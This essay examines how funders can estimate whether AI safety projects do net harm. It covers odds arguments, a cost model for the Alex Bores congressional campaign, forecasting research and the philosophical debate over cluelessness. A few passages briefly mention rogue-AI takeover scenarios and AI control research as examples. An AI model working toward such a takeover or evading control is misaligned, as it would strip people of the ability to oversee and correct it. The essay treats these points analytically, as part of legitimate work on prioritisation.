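The figure is easy to misread. Wiblin originally contrasted a 60% chance of a positive effect with a 40% chance of a "neutral or harmful" one, but he later said that almost all the work would probably make no difference and that he was comparing help with harm in the cases where it did. If a project has a 4% chance of making a difference, and the odds of help to harm are then 51 to 49, the chance of harm is only about 2%. *Why Even Experts Don't Know What to Do About AI Risk* reports Karnofsky's view as "a 49% chance his actions are making things worse", which is a fair paraphrase only if every action eventually helps or harms.

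Wiblin brought up "51/49" as shorthand from discussions ten years earlier about how hard it was to predict the effects of one's actions, and Karnofsky used it to express how unsure he is. It is not a measured frequency, since nobody has a record of which past safety projects helped and which did harm.

Karnofsky can consistently hold this view and keep working because expected value depends on the stakes as well as the odds. Suppose a project has a 50.5% chance of doing good and a 49.5% chance of doing an equal amount of harm. Its expected value is 0.505 − 0.495, or 1% of the gain, which could still be very large if the gain is a better future for everyone who will ever live. Karnofsky says the uncertainty partly offsets the large stakes, but he still considers AI safety a high-impact cause. He recommends that people who want a smaller but more reliable benefit consider farm animal welfare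 or global poverty.

This defence is fragile, however. With odds of 50.5 to 49.5, a loss just over 2% larger than the gain makes the expected value negative, and nobody can compare two possible futures of humanity precisely enough to rule that out.

Wiblin found it harder to see how doubling all kinds of safety work at once could do harm. He has a point, because some of the harms Karnofsky describes come from one project displacing a better one, and that is less of a danger if both grow. But more safety work could also create more false reassurance.

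The fund's staff are more optimistic than either man. They think the campaign is twice as likely to help as to harm (0.30 against 0.15). If they kept the total chance of an effect at 0.45 but split it 60 to 40 between help and harm, the expected value would be zero, and at 51 to 49 it would be about −0.10. Karnofsky thinks the chance of a negative effect approaches 50% for most work that touches policy, because such work tends either to centralise power or to spread it out. The staff may still be right if their figures cover only the next 20 years, but they should then judge every grant over the same period.

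### An estimate for a real campaign

Few people have published a detailed estimate for a political project in AI safety. In October 2025, on the day the New York legislator Alex Bores announced that he was running for Congress, Eric Neyman did so in *Consider donating to Alex Bores, author of the RAISE Act* (2025). The RAISE Act is the state AI law that Bores had sponsored. Neyman gave him a 20% chance of winning and estimated that $85,000 in donations that day would raise it by one percentage point:

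1. There was a 1.6% chance that Bores would lose the Democratic primary by fewer than 1,000 votes.
2. An extra vote would cost about $300 in advertising, so 1,000 votes would cost $300,000. Dividing by 1.6 gives about $190,000 for each percentage point.
3. Money given on the first day was worth 2.5 times as much as money given in 2026, because it would help attract endorsements. This brought the cost down to about $75,000.
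4. Donations might provoke more spending by the technology industry's super PAC, which made them about 10% less effective and brought the cost back up to about $85,000.

Neyman then estimated what a victory would be worth. He thought wise rather than unwise decisions by the US government would lower the risk of an existential catastrophe (one that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's future) by 5 percentage points. He attributed 10% of that to Congress, guessed that Bores would make Congress 2% better on AI, and doubled the result because Bores might later hold higher office. Multiplying these gives a 1 in 5,000 reduction in risk if Bores won. Each $85,000 would therefore reduce the risk by about 1 in 500,000.

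Neyman's calculation allowed for backlash only in its 10% discount. He thought there was an 80% chance that the super PAC would get involved however little Bores raised. In that case, an extra $1 million in donations might lead it to spend another $300,000. The same donations would also add 5 percentage points to the chance that it joined the race, and it would then spend about $2 million. Since he valued a dollar of super PAC money at about a quarter of a dollar in early donations, these effects cancelled 8.5% of the benefit, which he rounded up to 10%.

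A discount of this kind can lower the estimated value of a donation but can never make it negative. Neyman noticed that a defeat could make the super PAC look frightening, and he used this as one reason to round up. He gave no probability that the donations would leave AI policy worse off.

The following month, Michael Dickens (2025) rebuilt the election half of the model in *Epistemic Spot Check*, replacing most of the single figures with ranges. For donations made later in 2025, he found a 50% interval (a range with an even chance of containing the true value) of $36,000 to $380,000 per percentage point. He inferred that Neyman's interval for the same period would have been $49,000 to $210,000. Most of the extra width came from the cost of a vote, for which Dickens's interval spanned a factor of ten.

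Dickens said that the 10% discount for opposition spending "seems too low", but he centred his range on it because he had no evidence for a better figure. He called both that discount and the bonus for early money "completely made up". He also left out effects that did not depend on the election result, and noted that the model did not estimate what donors really cared about, the cost of preventing AI from causing extinction. He therefore checked only the easiest part, and he did not give a probability of net harm either.

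### How the race ended

*Update on the Alex Bores campaign* (2026) shows that Neyman had revised much of the estimate by April 2026. He now gave Bores a 30% chance of winning, partly because attack ads from Leading the Future, the industry's super PAC, had brought Bores favourable national coverage. But he thought $3,500 would raise that chance by only a little over 0.01 percentage points, a cost of roughly $350,000 per point. Donations no longer had the benefit of being early, and outside groups were spending far more than he had expected.

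He also described a way of causing harm that the original calculation had barely covered. He thought Leading the Future wanted to make an example of Bores, so that other politicians would be afraid to support AI safety if Bores lost. Friends in Washington had told him the tactic was working. *Consider Supporting Alex Bores* likewise warned that a defeat would make future politicians less likely to regulate AI. Both treated this risk as a reason to help Bores win.

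It is also a reason to hesitate before starting such a campaign. If the chance of winning is 20%, a defeat that did a quarter as much harm as a victory did good would cancel the expected benefit (0.20 × 1 = 0.80 × 0.25). If the chance is 30%, the defeat would have to do about 43% as much harm.

A small donor faced a different choice because Bores was running anyway. A donation that made him more likely to win also made a damaging defeat less likely. It could still do harm by drawing in opponents or making a defeat more conspicuous, and larger donations were more likely to do so.

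A week before the vote, Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi reported in *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (2026) that groups partly funded by Anthropic had spent more than $10 million supporting Bores, while Leading the Future had spent $7.6 million opposing him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had 39% of the vote to Bores's 35% with 85% counted, according to the Washington Examiner's *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler* (2026).

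Bores's loss does not show that Neyman's 20% or 30% was wrong, since a candidate with a 30% chance loses seven times out of ten. Bores finished well ahead of the 25% of the vote that Neyman originally guessed. If turnout was close to the 90,000 Neyman expected, the four-point gap was about 3,600 votes, too large for a few more small donations to have closed. That also fits his model, in which a loss by fewer than 1,000 votes had only a 1.6% chance.

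The spending is more informative. Leading the Future spent $7.6 million, nearly four times what Neyman had guessed it would spend on a race it was drawn into ($2 million). This supports but does not prove Dickens's suspicion that the discount was too low. The discount depended on how much of the spending was a response to donations, and the group might have spent nearly all of it anyway.

The result also cannot show whether the campaign did net harm. Some legislators may conclude that $10 million could not save a supporter of AI regulation, while others may notice how close he came. Axios reported the next day that candidates who favoured AI safety rules were "far from silenced". But the fear Neyman described would keep legislators from introducing bills, and election results don't measure that effect.

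### Models with an explicit chance of harm

In 2023 Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, published a model that treats backfire as a separate outcome. It compares projects in global health, animal welfare and the prevention of human extinction. The model simulates each project 150,000 times and randomly selects, each time, whether the project succeeds, does nothing or makes things worse. In some runs, for example, a project meant to prevent extinction causes it. An alternative would have been to account for a 30% chance of failure by reducing every result by 30%, much as Neyman did with opposition spending.

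By default, the model gives AI projects what Rethink Priorities calls a "nontrivial" chance of raising the risk. When the model included a very long future, the average result of 150,000 simulations kept switching between positive and negative. It stabilized only after billions of simulations, because a few rare runs with enormous gains or losses determined the average. Running more simulations reduces this sampling error, but it can't correct a bad guess about how often projects backfire.

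The developers also assumed that the model's inputs were unrelated to one another. They warned that if projects were more likely to backfire in futures where humanity spread rapidly through space, the expected value of preventing extinction could become "massively negative". The same problem arose in the fund's table of nine results, where linking the chance of harm to its size was enough to reverse the conclusion.

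A commenter on *Rethink Priorities' Cross-Cause Cost-Effectiveness Model* questioned how the model treated project size. In the model, the very large AI project was more likely to fail than the small one, but equally likely to backfire if it failed. The commenter expected a big project to be less likely to do nothing, and more likely both to succeed and to backfire. This seems right for political campaigns. If the fund doubled its budget to $4 million, it should raise P(harm) as well as P(help), because opponents would find a louder campaign harder to ignore.

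Even with perfect numbers, a fund might not want to maximise expected value. Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?* includes a method for comparing projects that gives extra weight to the worst differences a project could make. The invented fund could use a simple version of this, multiplying the expected harm by some factor before subtracting it from the expected benefit. At a factor of 1⅓, the campaign's value falls from 0.075 to zero.

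Suppose the fund could instead support a research project with a 7.5% chance of a gain of 1 and no chance of harm. Its expected value would also be 0.075, and giving more weight to harm wouldn't change it. A single score would make the two grants look identical, so the staff should record P(help), P(harm), the gain and the loss separately for each. The director can then decide openly how much extra weight harm deserves.

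## How well people foresee whether an intervention will help or harm

The fund's staff put the chance that their campaign does harm at 15%, and nobody can check that figure against the campaign itself. But researchers in a few other fields have tested many interventions against control groups, and have sometimes asked forecasters to predict the results beforehand.

### How often good ideas do harm

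In the 1970s, prisoners serving life sentences in New Jersey began giving aggressive talks to teenagers who had broken the law or seemed likely to, hoping to frighten them away from crime. A 1979 television documentary about the programme, known as "Scared Straight", reported that 16 of 17 young people had stayed out of trouble for the next three months. The documentary had no comparison group, so viewers could not tell how many would have done so anyway. More than 30 other places in the United States copied the programme.

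*Scared Straight and Other Juvenile Awareness Programs for Preventing Juvenile Delinquency* (Petrosino, Turpin-Petrosino and colleagues, 2013) covers nine randomised trials of such prison visits, the earliest from 1967, before the New Jersey programme began. The Cochrane edition of the review pools the seven trials with usable official records. The odds of offending were 1.68 times as high among young people who visited a prison as among those who did not (95% confidence interval 1.20 to 2.36). If 40 in 100 would have offended without a visit, about 53 would do so after one. But the programmes remained popular. A 2003 Illinois law required Chicago's schools to set one up, and a later television series by the documentary's producer became the highest-rated in its channel's history.

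The Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study, which began in Massachusetts in the 1930s, took much longer to show any harm. Psychologists matched boys in pairs on 142 characteristics, and a coin toss decided which boy in each pair got help. Paid counsellors visited the chosen boys about twice a month for an average of five and a half years, tutored them, took them on trips and supported their families. Follow-ups in 1948 and 1956 found no effect on crime. But thirty years after the programme ended, the men who had received help were more likely to have committed at least two crimes, to have shown symptoms of alcoholism or mental illness, and to have died before age 35.

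Welsh, Zane and colleagues (2019), in *Association of a Crime Prevention Program for Boys With Mortality*, traced the participants again 72 years after the programme. Of 235 pairs, 220 of the helped men and 210 of the others had died, a difference that could be due to chance, and they concluded that the earlier effect on deaths had not persisted. This is only weak reassurance, because the difference still pointed towards harm and nearly everyone in both groups had died by that age. However, Welsh, Zane and colleagues (2022), in *Cohort Profile*, cite another researcher's observation that the boys without counsellors had started out slightly better off on 19 of 20 measures. Some of the apparent harm may therefore have come from chance in the coin tosses that assigned boys to the two groups.

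Both projects resemble AI safety work in that capable people had a plausible theory and saw no damage for years. But they are famous because they went wrong, so although they show that harm is possible, they can't be used to estimate how common it is.

Estimating how often ideas help or harm requires a record of every idea tried, including the good ones. Technology companies keep such records because they test changes by showing them to a random sample of users. *Online randomized controlled experiments at scale* (Kohavi, Tang and colleagues, 2020) reports that about two-thirds of promising ideas failed to improve the measure they were meant to improve. At search engines the share was 80% to 90%. These figures combine ideas that did nothing with ideas that did harm. *Real-world experiments*, a Bytepawn blog post summarising a presentation on Microsoft's tests, separates the two. It reports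 that a third of ideas made things significantly better, a third made no significant difference and a third made things significantly worse.

*Beyond Winning*, published by the music service Spotify, reports that about 12% of experiments are wins in the two parts of the company that run most of them. Rydberg (2026), in *42% of Spotify experiments get rolled back. That's the point*, writes that the company withdraws 42% of its experiments after its monitoring detects that something has got worse. This is not a backfire rate as defined here, because the monitoring covers many measures, such as crashes, besides the one a team hoped to improve, and elsewhere Rydberg's explanation of the 42% includes ideas that merely failed to help. Spotify also sells the testing software.

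If the fund's campaign had Microsoft's odds, and harm 1.5 times as large as the benefit, its expected value would be about −0.17 instead of 0.075. Those odds may be too pessimistic for AI policy, which is young and may have more easy gains than a mature product. After years of tuning, a mature product has few easy improvements left, while a single bug can still make it worse. But product teams know their users, make small changes and can reverse a mistake within hours, and they still do harm about as often as they do good, so the fund's staff should be able to explain why they expect to do better.

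### Forecasting the results of trials

A base rate describes a typical project, so the fund also needs to know whether people can tell good projects from bad ones. In *Predicting Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Pope (2018) asked academic experts and non-experts to predict how 15 financial and psychological incentives would affect people's effort on a task. The average of the experts' forecasts was close to the actual results and more accurate than 96% of the individual forecasts. Experts with more citations, higher rank or more relevant experience did no better than the rest. As a group, the experts predicted the amounts of effort more accurately than non-experts, but they were no better at ranking the incentives.

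Later research covers many more kinds of study. On the Social Science Prediction Platform, a website where researchers invite predictions about their unfinished projects, people made 53,298 forecasts about 100 projects between 2020 and 2024. In *Forecasting Social Science*, DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025) compared the forecasts with the results, which were available for 66 of the projects. People expected larger effects than the studies found, but the average forecast was a good guide to which effects would be large. Academics were slightly more accurate than other people, but expertise in the particular field did not help. People who were more confident in their forecasts were less accurate, so the fund's director should not give extra weight to the adviser who sounds most confident.

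In *Expertise and Prediction Accuracy*, Grewenig, Gruendler and colleagues (2026) asked 127 economists and 6,200 German households to predict the results of an education-policy experiment. The households were far less accurate than the economists.

Experts can also struggle when all the options look reasonable. In a 2021 study, Katherine Milkman and colleagues tested 54 four-week programmes on about 61,000 gym members to see which would get them to exercise more. About 45% of the programmes significantly increased gym visits, but impartial judges failed to predict which would work best. A fund choosing between several sensible campaigns faces a similar problem.

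AI models now forecast trials too. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave six models economists' preregistered study plans and asked them to predict the size of each effect. To keep the models from recalling the answers, she used results that appeared after each model's knowledge cutoff and gave them no web access. The newest model, GPT-6 Astra, made 862 forecasts about 21 papers. Its median error was 0.053 standard deviations, about the distance between an average person and someone two places higher in a group of 100. Guessing the average effect from the other papers gave a median error of 0.082.

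The models also judged their own uncertainty fairly well. Vivalt asked for ranges that should contain the true result 80% of the time, and the ranges from five of the six models contained it between 75% and 83% of the time. The models' errors tended to be larger where their ranges were wider. This is an advantage over the human forecasters whose confidence was associated with lower accuracy. However, registered trials with detailed plans may be unusually easy to forecast. Models did better on studies with longer descriptions, and a political campaign has no protocol that specifies who will do what to whom.

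### Direction and size

A forecaster can have a small average error and still fail to spot harmful interventions. In Vivalt's sample, relatively few results or forecasts were negative. If 90 of 100 interventions help and ten do harm, someone who predicts that all of them will help gets the direction right 90% of the time but misses every backfire.

A forecast error of a given size also matters more when it hides a harmful effect. If a model forecasts an effect of 0.08 and the true effect is 0.03, the intervention is less useful than expected but still worth having. If it forecasts 0.03 and the true effect is −0.02, the error is again 0.05, but the intervention does harm.

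Models that simulate the people in an experiment seem to predict the direction of an effect better than its size. In *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) repeated three completed foreign-policy experiments with simulated participants, who responded in the same direction as the people had. Zhu and colleagues think such simulations can be informative even when they get the size of an effect wrong, and recommend using them to choose which ideas to test on people. *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (2026), which tests models against vaccination trials in Ghana and Sweden, cautions that most of the earlier successes came from online experiments in which people read a text and reported their attitudes. Models may also exaggerate the effects they correctly detect.

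Each question in those experiments was about one measured response. The fund cares about the total of many effects, some good and some bad, so misjudging the size of one effect can make it wrong about whether the total is good or bad. The benefits and harms of the fund's campaign are so nearly equal that a modest overestimate of the benefits would be enough to cause this mistake.

Forecasters recently got the direction wrong on a question that matters to AI safety. A non-profit called Active Site ran an eight-week trial in 2025 to see whether AI models help beginners with laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. It gave 153 beginners the materials and access to the internet, and gave about half of them AI models as well. Before the results came in, 77 people predicted them, including 30 "superforecasters", who have a record of unusually accurate forecasts. Parry, Williams and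 colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, report the median predictions:

| | Succeed with internet only | Succeed with internet and AI | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | +15 points |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | +8 points |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | +10 points |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 points |

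Every group of forecasters expected AI to help. About five beginners succeeded without it and four with it. The trial therefore detected no benefit, but with so few successes it could easily have missed a modest one. Parry and colleagues note that the superforecasters were the most accurate. Most of their advantage over the virologists came from better predicting how badly beginners would do in general. The two groups' median forecasts were almost the same for the difference AI would make, which the trial was designed to measure. Because the trial used models from mid-2025, its result is better evidence about the forecasters than about what current models can do.

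### What makes forecasts more accurate

The best-known evidence on improving forecasts comes from a tournament that an American intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015, in which thousands of volunteers predicted political and economic events around the world. Barbara Mellers, Philip Tetlock and colleagues randomly assigned some of them to receive training in probability or to work in teams, and both improved accuracy. The training took less than an hour, taught people to begin with base rates and average several estimates, and improved accuracy scores by roughly 6% to 11%. Grouping the top 2% of forecasters into teams also helped. Most of the questions had answers within months, and they were about which events would happen rather than the effects of a particular action.

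Intelligence agencies have put more effort into structured techniques such as analysis of competing hypotheses, which favours the explanation with the least evidence against it. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy*, tested it on 50 British analysts, half of whom had just been trained to use it. They had to judge which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to, given each tribe's share of the population (5%, 20%, 30% and 45%) and 12 clues, such as the languages he spoke. The correct probabilities, in the same order and assuming the clues were independent, were 8%, 15%, 46% and 31%.

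The analysts who used the technique were slightly less accurate than those who worked as they liked, though the difference could be due to chance. The four probabilities should have added up to 100%, but on average they came to 177% with the technique and 154% without it.

Mandel and colleagues then changed each analyst's figures by the smallest amount that made them add up to 100%. For example, 20%, 30%, 40% and 30% became 15%, 25%, 35% and 25%. This reduced the average error by 35%, and averaging the corrected figures of all 50 analysts brought the total reduction to 61%. A few crude answers to the same puzzle put these gains in perspective:

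| Answer | Average error per tribe |
| --- | --- |
| Random numbers | 0.33 |
| Analysts using the technique | 0.26 |
| Analysts working as they liked | 0.21 |
| All analysts, corrected to add up to 100% | 0.15 |
| 25% for every tribe | 0.135 |
| Each tribe's share of the population | 0.095 |
| Average of all 50 corrected answers | 0.09 |

Even after correction, a typical analyst did slightly worse than someone who ignored the evidence and gave each of the four tribes a 25% chance. Copying the population shares from the briefing was almost as accurate as combining the estimates of 50 professionals, but it would have named the wrong tribe as the most likely, so the clues did matter.

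The technique seems to have distracted people from those shares. *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) examined the same analysts' written work. Only three of the 25 who used the technique took the population shares into account, compared with 13 of the 25 who worked without it. Nine of 25 analysts chose the right tribe with the technique, and eight of 24 did so without it. Many of those using the technique also skipped steps, and only five followed its central rule of counting only the evidence against each explanation. Not following the rule may have been sensible, because under it an explanation with four strong points in its favour and one strong point against it loses to one with almost no support and one weak point against it.

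The technique's one clear benefit was that analysts who used it were much better at telling which clues were informative. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.68 with the clues' real value, compared with 0.17 for the other analysts. But among the analysts who used it, rating the clues well had almost no connection with getting the probabilities right. A pre-mortem or red team could likewise help a fund identify the right considerations without making anyone better at weighing them.

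Averaging takes little effort, and most of the benefit in this experiment came from the first three people. When Mandel and colleagues averaged random numbers, however, the error fell by about as much as it did for the analysts, because the average of many random answers is close to 25% for each tribe. Only the analysts' averages became better at ranking the tribes. And averaging can't remove a mistake that all five of the fund's estimators share.

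### When the forecast depends on a decision

A conditional forecast is a probability for an outcome if somebody takes a given action. The fund needs two, one for the risk if it pays for the campaign and one for the risk if it does not, because the campaign's effect is the difference between them.

Suppose an adviser tells a fund there is a 30% chance that large developers will cut back their voluntary testing by 2029 if the fund pays for a campaign, and a 20% chance if it does not. That ten-point gap is the adviser's whole case against the campaign. Once the fund pays, nobody can score the 20% forecast or the gap, because there is no control group. Over many grants, the fund could check whether the adviser's forecasts for the futures that did happen were well calibrated, but an adviser could pass that test and still be wrong about every gap.

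The condition can also carry information of its own. A state is more likely to pass an AI safety law after an alarming accident, and an accident is itself a sign that AI is dangerous. With some invented numbers:

| | Chance of this happening | Chance the bill then passes | Serious harm with the law | Serious harm without it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alarming accident | 30% | 80% | 15% | 20% |
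| No accident | 70% | 20% | 4% | 5% |

The law reduces the risk whether or not there is an accident. Yet a perfectly accurate forecaster would put the chance of serious harm at about 11% if the law passes and 6% if it fails, because most of the futures in which it passes include an accident. Someone who took this difference to be the law's effect would wrongly conclude that the law increases the risk.

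The fund can reduce this problem by asking about its own decision instead of whether the bill passes, and by telling the forecasters everything the director knows. The decision then gives them little new information. If two states look equally promising, the fund could also choose between them by tossing a coin, since the result is unrelated to how dangerous AI is.

Parry and colleagues' survey includes conditional forecasts that are easy to misread in this way. They asked people to imagine that somebody repeated the laboratory trial with newer models, and to estimate the chance that a human-caused disease outbreak would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage in 2028. The median estimate was 0.3% if 5% of the beginners with AI succeeded, 0.7% if 25% did and 1.3% if half did. The estimates rise because a higher success rate would be evidence that the models had become more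 useful to somebody making a virus, not because the trial would cause outbreaks. To learn what a policy would achieve, a government would have to ask about the policy itself, such as how likely an outbreak would be if the government required developers to block that kind of help.

Forecasts about the more distant future are harder to check. People could score the predictions about the first trial within months, but the outbreak forecasts concern 2028, and a year without an outbreak would hardly show whether 0.1% or 1% was the better estimate. Even the 15 forecasters who had predicted the trial best disagreed about the larger risk, with the middle half of their initial outbreak estimates running from 0.01% to 0.725%. After learning the trial's results, 26 of 65 forecasters lowered their outbreak estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them, although the range of estimates narrowed.

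If the fund checks its critics' predictions after a year, the early scores could mislead it. A prediction in 1939 that the Cambridge-Somerville counsellors would have no effect on crime would have looked right in 1948 and 1956, but wrong by the end of the 1970s.

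## Whether unforeseen possibilities make such estimates arbitrary

The forecasters in those studies answered questions that somebody had thought to ask. The fund's staff likewise estimated a 15% chance of harm, divided among four ways of doing damage that they had already imagined. Some philosophers argue that the ways nobody has imagined make such a figure arbitrary, so the fund has no more reason to act on 15% than on 5% or 30%. They direct this argument mainly at people who judge an action by its total effect on everyone, however distant.

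### Effects that cancel and effects that don't

Hilary Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), starts with someone who stops to help an old lady across the road. This delays both of them, and they delay other people by a few seconds. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and a few seconds can change which child. Everything that child does then depends partly on the decision to stop, and may matter far more than one safe crossing.

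These effects partly cancel out, but their net effect still tends to grow as their number increases. If each effect is a coin toss that makes the world one unit better or worse, the average size of the net effect is about 8 units after 100 tosses and about 80 after 10,000. Greaves concludes that nobody can be much more than 50% confident that helping the old lady will turn out better than walking on.

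She thinks this doesn't prevent us from deciding, because decisions depend on expected value. Helping might lead to the birth of a dictator, but so might walking on, through an exactly matching chain of events. Because we have no reason to think either more likely, the two possibilities cancel in the calculation, even though the actual effects won't.

Other effects have no such mirror image. Malaria nets save children, which changes the size of the population, and there are serious arguments both that a larger population is good and that it is bad. Aid may also make governments less willing to provide health care, which is similar to a worry an AI model raised for GiveWell about chlorine dispensers. Greaves uses the term "complex cluelessness" for cases like these, where people have some reason to think that one action's unforeseen effects will tend to be better than another's, some reason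 to think the opposite, and no clear way to weigh the two.

The fund is in this position. A modest testing law might make stronger laws easier to pass, or it might convince legislators that they have dealt with AI. These are separate claims about how politics works, and there is no reason to suppose that the two effects cancel out. *Cluelessness* leaves open the possibility that people should settle on their own probabilities and act on them. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited*, a later discussion note, argues that the distinction between the two kinds of case fails and that the problem is worse than Greaves believes.

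### DiGiovanni's argument

Anthony DiGiovanni (2025) takes the worry further in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*. Unawareness means not having thought of some of the possibilities that determine whether an action is good or bad. DiGiovanni also includes possibilities that people have thought of only in outline, such as "misaligned AI takes over", which covers futures of very different value. He groups all the futures that nobody has listed into a "catch-all".

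DiGiovanni doubts that the listed possibilities are a fair sample of the unlisted ones. If they were, the catch-all would be less of a problem. People who like to act may think more readily of an intervention's benefits, and cautious people of its harms. The possibilities people think of also depend on their interests, what they read and whom they talk to. Because the fund's staff have followed the Bores race, they will probably list a backlash from the industry and may overlook something less familiar.

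Discovering a new danger should also change how many more we expect to find, but nobody knows by how much. DiGiovanni's example is a campaign for the welfare of AI systems, which might help dangerous AIs take over by making people more sympathetic to them. Someone who has just thought of this should perhaps expect more bad surprises. To estimate how many more, they would need to know how likely they were to think of it if such dangers were common, and how likely if such dangers were rare.

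Since the evidence does not single out one set of numbers, DiGiovanni keeps all the plausible ones:

1. List the possibilities and add the catch-all.
2. Divide each broad possibility into more specific versions. An AI takeover might leave people with nothing, or with 1% of the part of the universe that can be reached.
3. Collect every way of assigning probabilities that the evidence allows. One assignment might give these two versions 80% and 20%, and another 20% and 80%.
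4. Calculate each action's expected value under every assignment.
5. Call one action better than another only if it has the higher expected value under all of them.

The fund's figures show how this can undo a positive estimate. Suppose the staff trust their expected value of 0.075 for the futures their list covers, but think something unlisted might decide the outcome. For all they know, the campaign's average effect in those other futures could be anywhere from −1 to +1.

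| Chance that something unlisted decides the outcome | Expected value if its average effect is −1 | If it is 0 | If it is +1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| 20% | −0.14 | 0.06 | 0.26 |
| 50% | −0.46 | 0.04 | 0.54 |

At 5%, the campaign beats doing nothing under every assignment. Above about 7%, the range includes zero, and DiGiovanni would call the two options incomparable rather than equally good. If they were equally good, any small improvement to the campaign would make it the better option, but if they are incomparable, the range still includes zero after a small improvement. The average of each row is positive, but DiGiovanni objects that equal weights are just another arbitrary choice.

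His own example is AI control, research on keeping AI systems from doing damage even if they work against their developers. He guesses that such a project could lower the chance of a future run by rogue AIs by up to two percentage points or raise it by up to one, and he says he made these numbers up. In one calculation, the project lowers that chance by two points and raises the chance of a future run by benevolent humans by one. If the AI-run future is worth 0.7 on his scale and the human-run future is worth 2, the project's value is +0.0058. If the human-run future is worth only 0.2, the project's value is −0.0122.

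That reversal requires believing that a future run by rogue AIs might be better than one run by benevolent humans. Many people who work on AI safety would reject this, and the fund can set it aside because it asks only about the risk from AI. DiGiovanni's separate argument, which does apply to the fund, is that even if everyone agrees on which outcome to prevent, an intervention may make that outcome more likely, for instance by making AI companies complacent, or may cause some other disaster, such as a war.

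He concludes that nobody has an impartial reason to prefer any available action to any other. Even Karnofsky's near-even odds would be unjustified, because they still make help slightly more likely than harm. But DiGiovanni (2026), in a summary also called *Cluelessness*, adds that this does not make every choice pointless, since people also have reasons such as honesty and compassion.

### Acting on a best guess

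The most common reply is that people have to choose something, so they should go with their best guess. DiGiovanni answers that having to choose gives them no reason to favor either option. Someone forced to bet on a coin they know nothing about has to say heads or tails, but being forced to bet gives them no evidence about the coin.

The philosopher William MacAskill has defended treating unpredictable effects as cancelling out in expectation, so the fund would need to consider only the effects it can estimate. DiGiovanni thinks this requires far too exact a balance, which each newly discovered consideration upsets. A reader of the summary replied that such discoveries were good news, because people could correct their estimates in whichever direction each one suggested. DiGiovanni answered that they suggest several directions at once, and that it is unclear how to combine them.

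Others point out that people's guesses are somewhat better than chance, as forecasting research shows for near-term questions. DiGiovanni accepts this as weak evidence for best guesses. But he thinks it must be weighed against the biases in which possibilities people notice, and he sees no clear way to do that.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo objected that unawareness affects ordinary decisions too. Someone eating a sandwich can't list every way it might kill them, yet they aren't clueless about whether to eat it. DiGiovanni replies that the difference is one of degree. People understand sandwiches well and have eaten many safely, so any reasonable way of filling in the missing details gives the same answer. He thinks estimates of total effects on the world clearly do depend on arbitrary choices, because people understand the causes poorly and have often discovered considerations that reversed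 their view.

This part of the argument is the most open to doubt. If arbitrariness is a matter of degree, some decisions must be close to the line, and DiGiovanni has no measurement showing where it falls. The effects of a state testing law are much harder to predict than those of a sandwich, but the law's effect on what a few companies do over the next three years is far easier to predict than its effect on the next million years.

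*Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* objects that hard questions are not necessarily hopeless, and that it is too soon to conclude that careful investigation could never help. DiGiovanni's position is a little milder than the view it rejects. He told a reader that people with much more evidence and better theories might be able to compare some actions, though he thinks reaching that point would be very hard.

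### The 2026 competition

In August 2026 the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to do as much good as possible, held a competition for critiques of DiGiovanni's argument. *Results* (Aldred and Tremlett, 2026) reports that it drew 76 essays. Elliott Thornley won the first prize of $2,500 by arguing that DiGiovanni's premises rule out some choices after all.

Suppose, for example, that the fund has no idea how likely testing laws are to make developers more careful. Grant A is worth 100 if they do and nothing if they don't, Grant B is worth the reverse, and Grant C is worth 40 either way. C has a higher expected value than A if the probability is below 40%, and a higher one than B if it is above 60%, so neither A nor B is better than C at every probability. But tossing a coin to choose between A and B has an expected value of 50 whatever the probability is. That is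 always higher than C's 40, so the fund has a reason not to choose C.

Jesse Clifton, one of the three judges, called this "a really neat argument" but said it did not move him much. The actions it does not rule out may be best under one assignment and terrible under another. For example, he said, continuing to work for a relatively responsible AI company might look best on one view and terrible on another that recommends campaigning for a pause in AI development.

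Magnus Vinding shared second place for an essay criticising the rule that an action must win under every assignment. Under that rule, a single exception prevents any verdict, even one that would otherwise be clear. He suggested measuring how strongly the numbers favour one option, for example by dividing the difference between the midpoints of the two ranges by half their combined width.

In the fund's 20% row, the campaign's range has a midpoint of 0.06 and a half-width of 0.20. Because doing nothing is worth exactly zero, the campaign's score is the midpoint divided by the half-width, which is 0.3. In the 5% row it scores about 1.4, and any score above 1 means the campaign beats doing nothing under every assignment. Clifton's main worry was that nobody can say where the ranges end. If the staff extended the worst case in the 20% row from −1 to −2, the score would fall to about −0.13, which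 favours doing nothing.

The other second prize went to a defence of bracketing, which means basing decisions only on the effects one isn't clueless about. The essay proposed asking how an action affects each person and ignoring the people for whom nobody can tell. DiGiovanni, who was also a judge, praised its method but doubted that it would give much guidance. Donating malaria nets, for example, seems good for some people in the far future and bad for others. He notes in his summary that people who accept bracketing should arguably work on near-term causes.

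Other entrants made the shortlist but did not win. *Unawareness as a computational constraint*, by Ben West, compares hearing a new argument to receiving the result of a calculation one could already have done from known facts. Toby Crisford's *A case for ignoring unawareness* proposes assuming that DiGiovanni is wrong, because if he is right, there is no good reason to choose anything else. DiGiovanni had replied in advance that other values would still give people reasons.

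The judges did not award a further prize of up to $50,000, because none of the essays had significantly changed their minds. Their decision is weak evidence about who is right, because DiGiovanni was judging attacks on his own argument, and Clifton, another judge, had contributed key points to it. The third judge was Andreas Mogensen, a philosopher who has also written about cluelessness. Aldred and Tremlett say that the prize remains open.

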